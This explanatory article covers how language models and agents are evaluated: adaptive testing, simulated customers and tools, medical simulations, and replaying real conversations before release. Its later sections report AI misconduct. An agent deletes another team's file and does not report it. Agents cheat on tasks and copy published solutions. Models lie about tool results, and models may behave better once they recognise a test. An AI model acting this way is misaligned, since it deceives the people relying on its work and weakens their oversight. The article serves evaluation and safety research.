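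For phi-4, the new prompts barely helped. After the search, the short test still gave 2.80 and the full set 2.26, although the stated standard errors were only 0.048 and 0.026. A gap of 0.54 is the difference between passing a prompt 50% of the time and passing it 63% of the time. The standard errors are too small because they treat the prompts' difficulties as known and assume that the Rasch formula is right.

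This gives the test headroom, since its scale can be extended when a model outgrows it. But none of the five new models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how well nine fairly small reference models could calibrate prompts for a leading model. If all nine fail a prompt every time, their answers can't show how hard it is.

### QuickScope

Sometimes the tester wants to know where a model fails, not how good it is overall. A benchmark built from templates makes this possible, because the tester can generate many versions of one kind of question and see whether the failures persist. But it is hard to choose which templates to focus on. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 templates, the model gets each one wrong half the time, and the tester tries each three times. About 125 templates will produce three wrong answers by chance, so the model will seem to always fail them.

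*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) treats the search as a sequential decision problem in which every call to the model costs money, every result is partly luck, and the results so far should determine which template to try next. It adapts COUP, an algorithm for finding good settings for software. QuickScope keeps a list of templates, with a lower and an upper bound on the error rate for each. It divides its calls between the template with the highest measured error rate and whichever other template has the highest upper bound, since that template's true error rate might be higher. It also keeps adding templates, about half at random and the rest using a program's predictions of which untried templates are hard.

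Once the lower bound on a template's error rate passes a set threshold, such as 90%, QuickScope can certify the template as hard and use the remaining calls on other templates.

In the main experiment, QuickScope made 20,000 calls to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on each of three benchmarks: DyVal (mostly arithmetic and logic), Grid Reasoning (puzzles on a grid) and STEER-ME (multiple-choice economics). The comparison method spread the same number of calls evenly. Lundy and colleagues then retested the templates that each method had ranked hardest, until each template had at least 200 results. On DyVal and Grid Reasoning, the ten templates QuickScope ranked hardest had an average error rate above 99%, compared with below 98% for the comparison method's top ten.

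That difference in averages is small. QuickScope's bounds are more useful, because on those two benchmarks the retested error rates for all of the top 100 templates fell inside the original bounds. A developer could therefore trust the list without retesting it. The economics results were noisier.

The weak spots a test finds depend on what the tester asks for. On DyVal, QuickScope mostly found long chains of calculation when it searched for the highest error rate, and short ones when it gave extra weight to errors on simple problems. Only 6 templates appeared in both top-100 lists. The model's error rate on the top ten short problems was still about 91%. These failures are more worrying for most users, because few people would think to check the answer to such a simple problem.

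### Where the assumptions can fail

#### One scale for different strengths

Basic item response theory rates every model on a single scale, but one model may be good at arithmetic and poor at policy questions while another is the reverse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this single-scale assumption with 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' results across the eight safety benchmarks and fitted the data badly. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

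Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. A single "safety ability" score would hide this trade-off. The usual solution is to give each ability its own scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three tests of 25 questions, and Dynamic Boundary Evaluation puts its four behaviours on separate scales. This works if the testers know beforehand which abilities to separate.

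Even on one scale, models that get the same share of questions right can differ in estimated ability. Li and colleagues describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on the harder questions. If most of the broadband company's customers ask easy questions, the company might reasonably prefer the second model.

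#### Difficulties that go out of date

Adaptive tests estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of earlier test-takers, but newer models may find different questions hard. Li and colleagues checked this on ARC, a set of school science questions. They estimated difficulties from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later ones. Under the strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they mixed old and new models. The error in predicted accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the mixed group.

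That is a tolerable loss, but the test covered open models from a fairly short period. Leaked questions could do more damage. If later models have memorised a hard question, they will get credit for an ability they lack, and each question in a 40-question test has a large effect on the score. Ling and colleagues recommend checking shortened tests on newly released models and refreshing them when they stop separating models well. Old difficulty estimates are still good enough for a quick comparison during development, when a full run can follow later.

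#### Hard questions and average performance

An adaptive test that perfectly matched its questions to each model's ability would give every model a score of about 50%, and QuickScope's hardest templates give a score near zero. Neither score measures the model's overall accuracy. The tester can estimate that accuracy only by correcting for how the questions were chosen.

Suppose the broadband company has 1,000 questions, 900 routine and 100 about refunds, and tests the model on 60 of each, chosen at random. The model gets 57 routine questions and 36 refund questions right. The plain average is 93 out of 120, or 77.5%. But each routine question in the test represents 15 in the pool, and each refund question represents 1.67. With those weights, the model would get 855 + 60 = 915 of the 1,000 right, or 91.5%.

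In an adaptive test the chances of selection change after every answer. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, handle this by calculating a separate estimate in each round and averaging them at the end:

estimate for one round = average predicted score + (z − p) / (N × q)

Here z is 1 if the model passed the chosen question and 0 if it failed, p is the predicted chance of passing, N is the number of questions in the pool, and q is the chance that the procedure would choose that question. The predictions are based on earlier models' results. The second term corrects errors in the predictions on average, so the estimate is unbiased even when the statistical model behind them is wrong. In the best cases, the method needed a fifth as many questions as random sampling to reach the same margin of error.

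The correction works only if every question has some chance of being selected. A test that always picks the most informative question doesn't meet this condition, and reweighting the answers afterwards can't fix that. The tester has to build in randomness from the start and record the selection probabilities. But Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tried a revised version on eight datasets and found that simpler methods, including plain random sampling, were sometimes more efficient.

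The corrected figure is also an average over the pool, so it depends on the mix of topics chosen for the pool. If a third of the company's customers write about refunds, rather than a tenth as in the pool, the same model would answer about 83% of their questions correctly instead of 91.5%, even if the pool's questions were perfectly realistic.

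## Tests with simulated users, tools and workplaces

A customer-service agent's reply affects what the customer says next, and a refund changes the account that the agent will look up a minute later. Question-and-answer tests leave this out, so some evaluations stage the whole job. They have four parts:

- The scenario sets out the situation, the customer's goal and the rules the agent must follow.
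- The simulated user, usually another language model with private instructions, writes the customer's messages.
- The tools let the agent look things up and change them. They are stateful if one action affects what later calls return.
- The grader checks the final state of the database, reads the transcript, or does both.

τ-bench, a well-known example, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An agent passes a task only if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

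### A refund the rules forbid

Suppose the broadband company writes a scenario about Dana, who pays £30 a month. The company charged her twice in March. She also wants her £30 back for February, when she was away all month. The rules allow refunds for duplicate payments but not for unused months. The simulated user's instructions are to raise February only after March is settled, and to threaten to leave if the agent refuses.

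The simulated customer complains that £60 has gone from Dana's bank account. The message gives no account number, so the agent has to ask for one. Its lookup tool then returns two £30 payments on 3 March. The agent refunds one, and the database records the refund. The customer then asks for February's money too, and threatens to cancel when the agent explains that a company rule forbids it. The refund tool would accept a second refund, because the company put the rule in the agent's instructions rather than in the software.

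| What the agent does about February | Database check | Transcript check |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains the rule | Pass | Pass |
| Issues the refund and says so | Fail | Fail |
| Promises the refund but issues nothing | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses, but issues the refund anyway | Fail | Pass |

The company needs both checks, since each misses a mistake that the other catches.

None of its 500 written questions could reveal these mistakes, because the pressure on the agent begins only after it refuses. Simulation also lets the company test rare situations. The company may get only two disputes a year over the account of a customer who has died, but it can simulate a hundred in an afternoon without upsetting a bereaved family.

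### Once in eight tries, or eight times out of eight

An agent that handles Dana correctly today may give in tomorrow, so testers run each scenario several times. They can then report either of two very different figures. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent,

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k tries = p^k

Papers usually write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. The two are easy to confuse. If each of eight independent attempts has a 0.9 chance of success, at least one success is practically certain, but all eight succeed only about 43% of the time.

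A programmer with a reliable set of tests can try eight fixes and keep one that works, so one success is enough. But if eight customers come to the broadband company with Dana's complaint, it has to handle all eight refunds correctly.

Two agents with the same 90% average over many scenarios can differ in how reliably they repeat a success. An agent that passes every scenario 90% of the time will pass eight runs in a row in about 43% of scenarios, while one that always passes nine scenarios out of ten and always fails the tenth will do so in 90%. The second agent is probably easier to manage, because the company can find the situations it always fails and send them to staff.

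### Simulated users and real people

Real customers are often less helpful than the models that play them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%.

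The difference may arise because, in the transcripts, simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while people supplied less information and complained more. About 29% of human messages were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. The agent had lower success rates with four models specially trained to imitate users or behave like humans than it had with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

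Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person didn't fix this problem. In a small trial on 50 tasks, this prompt brought some of GPT-5-mini's habits closer to those of people, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Seshadri and colleagues found a less uniform error, with simulation underestimating an agent's success on some tasks and overestimating it on others. On the full set of retail tasks, changing only the simulator raised GPT-4o's success rate as an agent from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then gave people 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had passed three of the five.

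Part of the first gap is probably chance. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were likely not that hard. Chance doesn't explain the second gap, because the agent averaged about 68% on all the retail tasks, and new runs of the tasks with middling scores should, if anything, have gone better.

The simulator's results were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded with 39.4% of the first group and 50.6% of the second, a difference that a company testing only with simulated customers would not have seen.

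In both studies, paid participants acted out someone else's problem, so the success rates do not measure performance in deployment either, even though the participants wrote their own messages.

A simulator that favours one agent is more dangerous than one that makes every agent look 10 points better, because a buyer could still use the second to rank agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested this kind of bias by making the simulated user give more favourable feedback to a selected agent. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, and none of four existing methods for checking simulators detected it. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

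### When the grader and the customer disagree

Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check. They said it had failed or only partially succeeded in a third of the conversations that passed.

The check wasn't necessarily wrong each time. An agent that paid Dana for February would please the customer but fail the database check, and one that correctly refused would pass the check but displease the customer. But flawed grading causes some of the disagreement, because a customer's problem can have more than one acceptable solution and τ-bench accepts only one. Later audits also found faults in the version of the test that the study used.

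A language model used as a grader can accept more than one solution, but it also makes errors. Patel and colleagues report that, on 30 industrial maintenance scenarios, a model's marks agreed with experts' marks at 0.61, where 1 is perfect, while experts agreed with one another at between 0.74 and 0.82. Patel and colleagues also describe a program that compares an agent's actions with a solution written by people. In a check against 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the program passed deserved to pass, and it passed 95% of all the runs that deserved to. A program like this is the better choice when people can define success in advance. When they can't, testers can measure how often a model grader errs and correct the score for it.

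### From simulation to live customers

Few companies publish results from both simulated and real customers. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, did so for agents that help customers with their bank cards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of a card-delivery agent that the bank had already deployed. A language model checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, and the table gives the average failure rate.

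| Version | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 29.7% |

The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation of 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high, is weak evidence with only four versions, because a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. The same model scored both sets of conversations, so anything it tends to miss would affect both sets of scores.

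The comparison with a simpler simulator is more persuasive. Alcobaça and colleagues prompted a strong language model to play the customer without the planning software in their main simulator, and this simpler setup ranked the best version last.

Even the better simulator wrote far more than real customers did, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. Nearly a quarter of real customers sent only one message. Staff who read a mix of 100 real and simulated transcripts classified 77 correctly.

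Nubank then used simulation to develop a successor that handles more kinds of card request. From five versions, it chose one that transferred customers to staff unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first. In a live trial, the new agent raised the share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points. Its customer recommendation score (the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors) rose by 36.7 points.

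Those are large gains, but the live trial compared the new agent with the old card-delivery agent, while the simulation had compared five versions of the new one. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the simulation predicted the size of the improvement, or even whether the version that did best in simulation was the best of the five.

A later trial came closer to a proper test. The bank simulated more than 16,000 conversations with 29 configurations of cheaper open models and chose Qwen3.5 as a possible replacement for GPT-5.2. Qwen left 22.6% of simulated conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.2, but it failed to retrieve the right status information in 35.2% of them, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. Engineers revised Qwen's prompt before the trial to reduce these retrieval failures. With real customers, Qwen raised the share of cases completed without staff by 8.8 percentage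 points, and the recommendation score didn't change significantly.

Simulation clearly helped the bank find a good candidate without trying 29 configurations on customers. Nobody knows how many of the rejected configurations would have done as well. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, so they have an interest in a good result.

#### What the mocked tools left out

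During these simulations, the agent's requests to look up or change an account never reached the bank's systems. Instead, a language model generated simulated replies in the right format, which were meant to be consistent with earlier replies. This protects customers' data but leaves the systems behind the tools untested, including their delays, stored records and the side effects of each action.

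The broadband company's mocked refund tool might always confirm refunds immediately, while the real payment system might take 40 seconds. An agent that treats the delay as a failure could send the request again and refund Dana twice. The company could test for this with a working copy of its payment system, and could make the mocked replies more realistic by basing them on production logs.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

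*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes SDBench, a benchmark Microsoft built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of a simulated patient's case and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" model has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The score covers both accuracy and the cost of the tests.

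In that early version, Microsoft's system MAI-DxO got 85.5% of the cases right, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had worked without the textbooks or colleagues that doctors rely on in practice.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 partly addresses this. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83% of the hard cases right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. Blanco's *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (2026) gives 22% for physicians without them, so books and websites helped a good deal but closed only a small part of the gap. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

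Generalists working alone are still an odd comparison group for the hard cases, because patients with such puzzling illnesses usually end up with specialists or a team.

The simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one, because the gatekeeper answers from a complete written record, while a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. In Bean's study of medical chatbots, accuracy in naming a relevant condition fell by about 60 points when members of the public had to pass on the details. Every journal case has a difficult diagnosis, so the cases can't show how often the system would order needless tests for someone with an ordinary headache. Microsoft's study estimated test costs, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it didn't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

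Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at several stages of care. At triage, it gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for a physician. This lead is much smaller than the one in Microsoft's simulation, but the model was older and the cases were different. The patients had already been treated, so the model's answers did not affect their care.

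### Cheating rates

Other tests place an agent in a simulated workplace and examine how it does the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and runs each variant with five repeats. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

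The results cover 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst, in 62.8%. These differences are large enough that a buyer can probably use them to decide which models to worry about.

The percentages are harder to use. Each is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a rate of 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and never in the rest. Gray Swan also keeps the items private, which makes it harder for buyers to check whether the items resemble the work they need done.

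Cheating rates can change greatly with the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. 33% of agents cheated when they knew that work passing the visible tests would count and had no earlier submissions to look at. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Neither figure is the models' "true" cheating rate, and the rate in an office where agents share their work might be closer to 94%.

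The measured rate also depends on how well the grader spots cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions. The report treats its results as lower bounds because the model may have missed cases. NIST had people confirm each successful cheat that its tool found, but also warns that the tool may have missed others.

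Two audits of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench gave very different results. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a later audit by the security company Dreadnode, in which 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the web for published solutions. Dreadnode counted only successful runs, but its figure would still be about 15% as a share of all runs. The models and test conditions also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from cheating that NIST missed.

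The average success rate in Dreadnode's study fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when passes obtained by cheating were excluded. The study's strictest warning against cheating reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though some models cheated more after a warning.

### Automated auditors

People can write only so many scenarios, so some developers have a model invent them. With Anthropic's tool Petri, released in 2025, a researcher describes a worry, such as an agent giving in to pressure. An auditor model makes up a situation, plays the user, and supplies the results of any tools used by the model being tested. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A separate model reads the transcripts and marks the worrying ones for people to check.

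This is a cheap way to find failures that nobody had thought of, but the share of conversations in which it finds one is not the failure's prevalence, meaning how common it is in use. Prevalence depends on how often each situation comes up:

prevalence = Σ (share of real conversations in situation s) × (failure rate in situation s)

An auditor replaces those shares with its own selection of situations, favoring ones where it expects trouble. Suppose it soon learns that the broadband company's agent often gives in to customers who say a manager has already approved the refund, and it gets a forbidden refund in 150 of 1,000 conversations, or 15%. If one real customer in 2,000 says this, and the agent gives in 30% of the time, the prevalence of this failure is 0.015%, a thousandth of the auditor's figure.

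A simulated test can also make the agent look better than it is. If the auditor never plays a customer with two accounts, it won't discover that the agent regularly refunds the wrong one. The agent may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with customers.

In contests between human attackers, the success rate depends on who is attacking. In a challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute, people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to misbehave and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4%. Gray Swan's tracker reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million later attempts, or 2.8%. The models, the targets and the attackers had all changed, so the lower rate doesn't show that models had become safer. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people in the later figures ever succeeded, so a more skilled group would have produced a higher rate against the same models.

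The broadband company should fix the manager trick however rare it is, since customers who learn that it works will tell others. To estimate how many refunds the trick now causes, the company would have to count how often customers try it in real conversations.

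## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

The broadband company could count attempts at the manager trick in its own logs. It could also test a new model before launch by giving it logged messages that customers had sent to the old one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared forecasts made this way with what ChatGPT did after release. It is probably the most direct published test of whether an evaluation predicts behavior in deployment.

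### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that came after them.
2. Give what remains of each conversation, called the prefix, to the new model and let it write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
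4. Add any new kind to the list, then fix the grader's instructions for every kind on it.
5. Record the share of replies that the grader flags, which is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose the company replays 20,000 conversations and the new model promises a forbidden refund in 12 of them. The forecast is 60 per 100,000 replies. If the rate after launch turns out to be 40, the forecast was 1.5 times too high. Williams and colleagues measure error in this way, by dividing the larger rate by the smaller:

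error = max(forecast / real rate, real rate / forecast)

A forecast of 26.7 would also miss by a factor of 1.5. They add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

A replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't need a simulated user to write the next message. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of four reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

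The "real rate" here is the share of real replies that the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, flagged. As in Nubank's comparison of simulated and real customers, anything the grader misses lowers both figures, so they can agree and still be too low.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already had a test for the same purpose, which used difficult prompts from real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues asked which method better predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They focused on behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

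Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases that both methods covered (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. Replay still looks better, but ten cases are too few to show by how much.

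Replay also covers behaviours for which nobody has collected difficult prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, it correctly predicted the direction of the larger changes 84% of the time.

### Predicting the rate

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

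Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and common ones usually stay common when the model changes, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, replay adds almost nothing to this correlation. GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with GPT-5.4's real rates at about 0.87 on the log scale, and the replay forecasts have almost exactly the same correlation.

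So "same rate as last time" is a hard forecast to beat, and Williams and colleagues had preregistered a comparison with it. That means they publicly recorded their hypothesis and scoring rule before looking at the results. For each behaviour, the score is

penalty = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies checked and K the number flagged. A lower penalty is better. The formula punishes a forecast severely if it puts the rate near zero and many cases then appear.

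Replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. A test gave no evidence that replay was better on average (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Replay forecast | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Real rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
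| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which the old rate could not have shown. But two of its forecasts were far off. One was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 21 times that, while the old rate was off by a factor of about three. The other was for fabricated facts, and it added more to replay's penalty under this scoring rule because the behaviour is so common. If fabricated facts were excluded, replay's average penalty would have been lower than the old rate's.

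Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better on the behaviours that changed more. It was more accurate than the old rate on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. However, this division favours replay, because the old rate is guaranteed to be off by at least that factor for every behaviour in the first group, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in that group.

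Replay did beat the difficult prompts at predicting rates, on six of nine behaviours. But turning a score on those prompts into a rate requires a formula, and the researchers fitted a separate one for each behaviour:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

Only three earlier models were available for estimating the formula's α and β. For non-violent wrongdoing, the formula predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 and replay predicted 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4. Almost any sensible method would have been more accurate than the formula in this category.

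#### Forecasts revised after release

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The headline results use the April forecasts. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered but doesn't mention the revision.

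The forecasts actually made before the release did not convincingly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the alternatives. Correcting them made replay look worse, raising the first p-value from 0.20 to 0.66 and the second from 0.006 to 0.047. They published every version and say the surviving result against the difficult prompts shouldn't count as confirmed. This openness makes the paper easier to trust, but its main findings are weaker than its summary suggests.

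#### Finding new misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their automated search on a simulated deployment of that model and found the behaviour, so a search before release would have caught it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. A search of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the study has no second case to check.

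### Where the errors came from

A replay can misestimate the real rate because the conversations are out of date or because the set-up differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Those conversations come from the model being tested, so they aren't out of date, and any gap between the replay's rate and the real rate comes from the set-up.

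Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 20 per 100,000. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying the old model's gives 15. The set-up therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of 2, and using old conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is off by a factor of only 1.33, even though each error is larger than that.

For GPT-5.4, the set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mostly blame the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed the problem. If they are right, later forecasts should be much more accurate.

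Using old conversations did little harm to the predictions in this case, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models that people used in similar ways a few months apart. When a model can do something new, people will make requests that no old log contains. Rates also changed a good deal while the same model was in use, often more than they did from one model to the next. That may be a reason to replay only the latest conversations, though OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during those periods.

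### When the new model uses tools

If the company replays Dana's conversation and the new model calls the real refund tool, Dana gets another £30. If the tool does nothing, the model may detect this and behave differently. OpenAI faced the same problem with Codex, its coding agent, which can delete files and send messages. Like Nubank, OpenAI has another language model write the tools' replies.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the model that played the tools four kinds of help:

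- The original session, so that an identical request gets an identical reply.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run harmless commands.
- A searchable collection of past tool requests and replies.
- Access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

In the realism test, GPT-5.4 saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

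A pass depends on how good the judge is. Over eight rounds, the researchers refined the judge's instructions as they improved the simulator. In later tests with a newer judge and newer models, the simulated session won somewhat less often, 42% of the time in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and 42.6% in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A convincing session could still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, though OpenAI reports that replaying GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 gave rates just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

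### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) traces the term to *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), whose title is its main finding.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare traditional tests with real conversations in three ways. They showed each transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the reasoning the model wrote while responding for statements that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

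| Share of transcripts | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. The fresh copy called 5.1% of them tests.

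The first row shows how well the model can identify tests when asked to, and it may identify fewer while doing a task. It mostly relied on the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for homework help. Replay avoids most of these clues because real people wrote the messages.

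#### Does awareness change behaviour?

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding a mistake from its user. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. The share of cases in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers thought awareness of being tested probably explained part of the drop.

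At OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that this reasoning grew during training meant only to make o3 more capable. On alignment tests, the share of answers that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though that training had included no such tests. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down what it was thinking.

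Newer studies reach conflicting conclusions about how much evaluation awareness matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites both *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, and *Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety*, from the research company Goodfire.

They may disagree partly because "awareness" covers several things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models can detect test-like situations and that this measurably affects safety results, but its six measures of awareness were barely correlated.

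Heidari and colleagues found a similar split inside six open models. Each model had a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from real conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no mention of being tested, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which answers did. When the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the "test" side of the pattern, the model usually mentioned being tested more often, but the pattern may also reflect other differences between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one.

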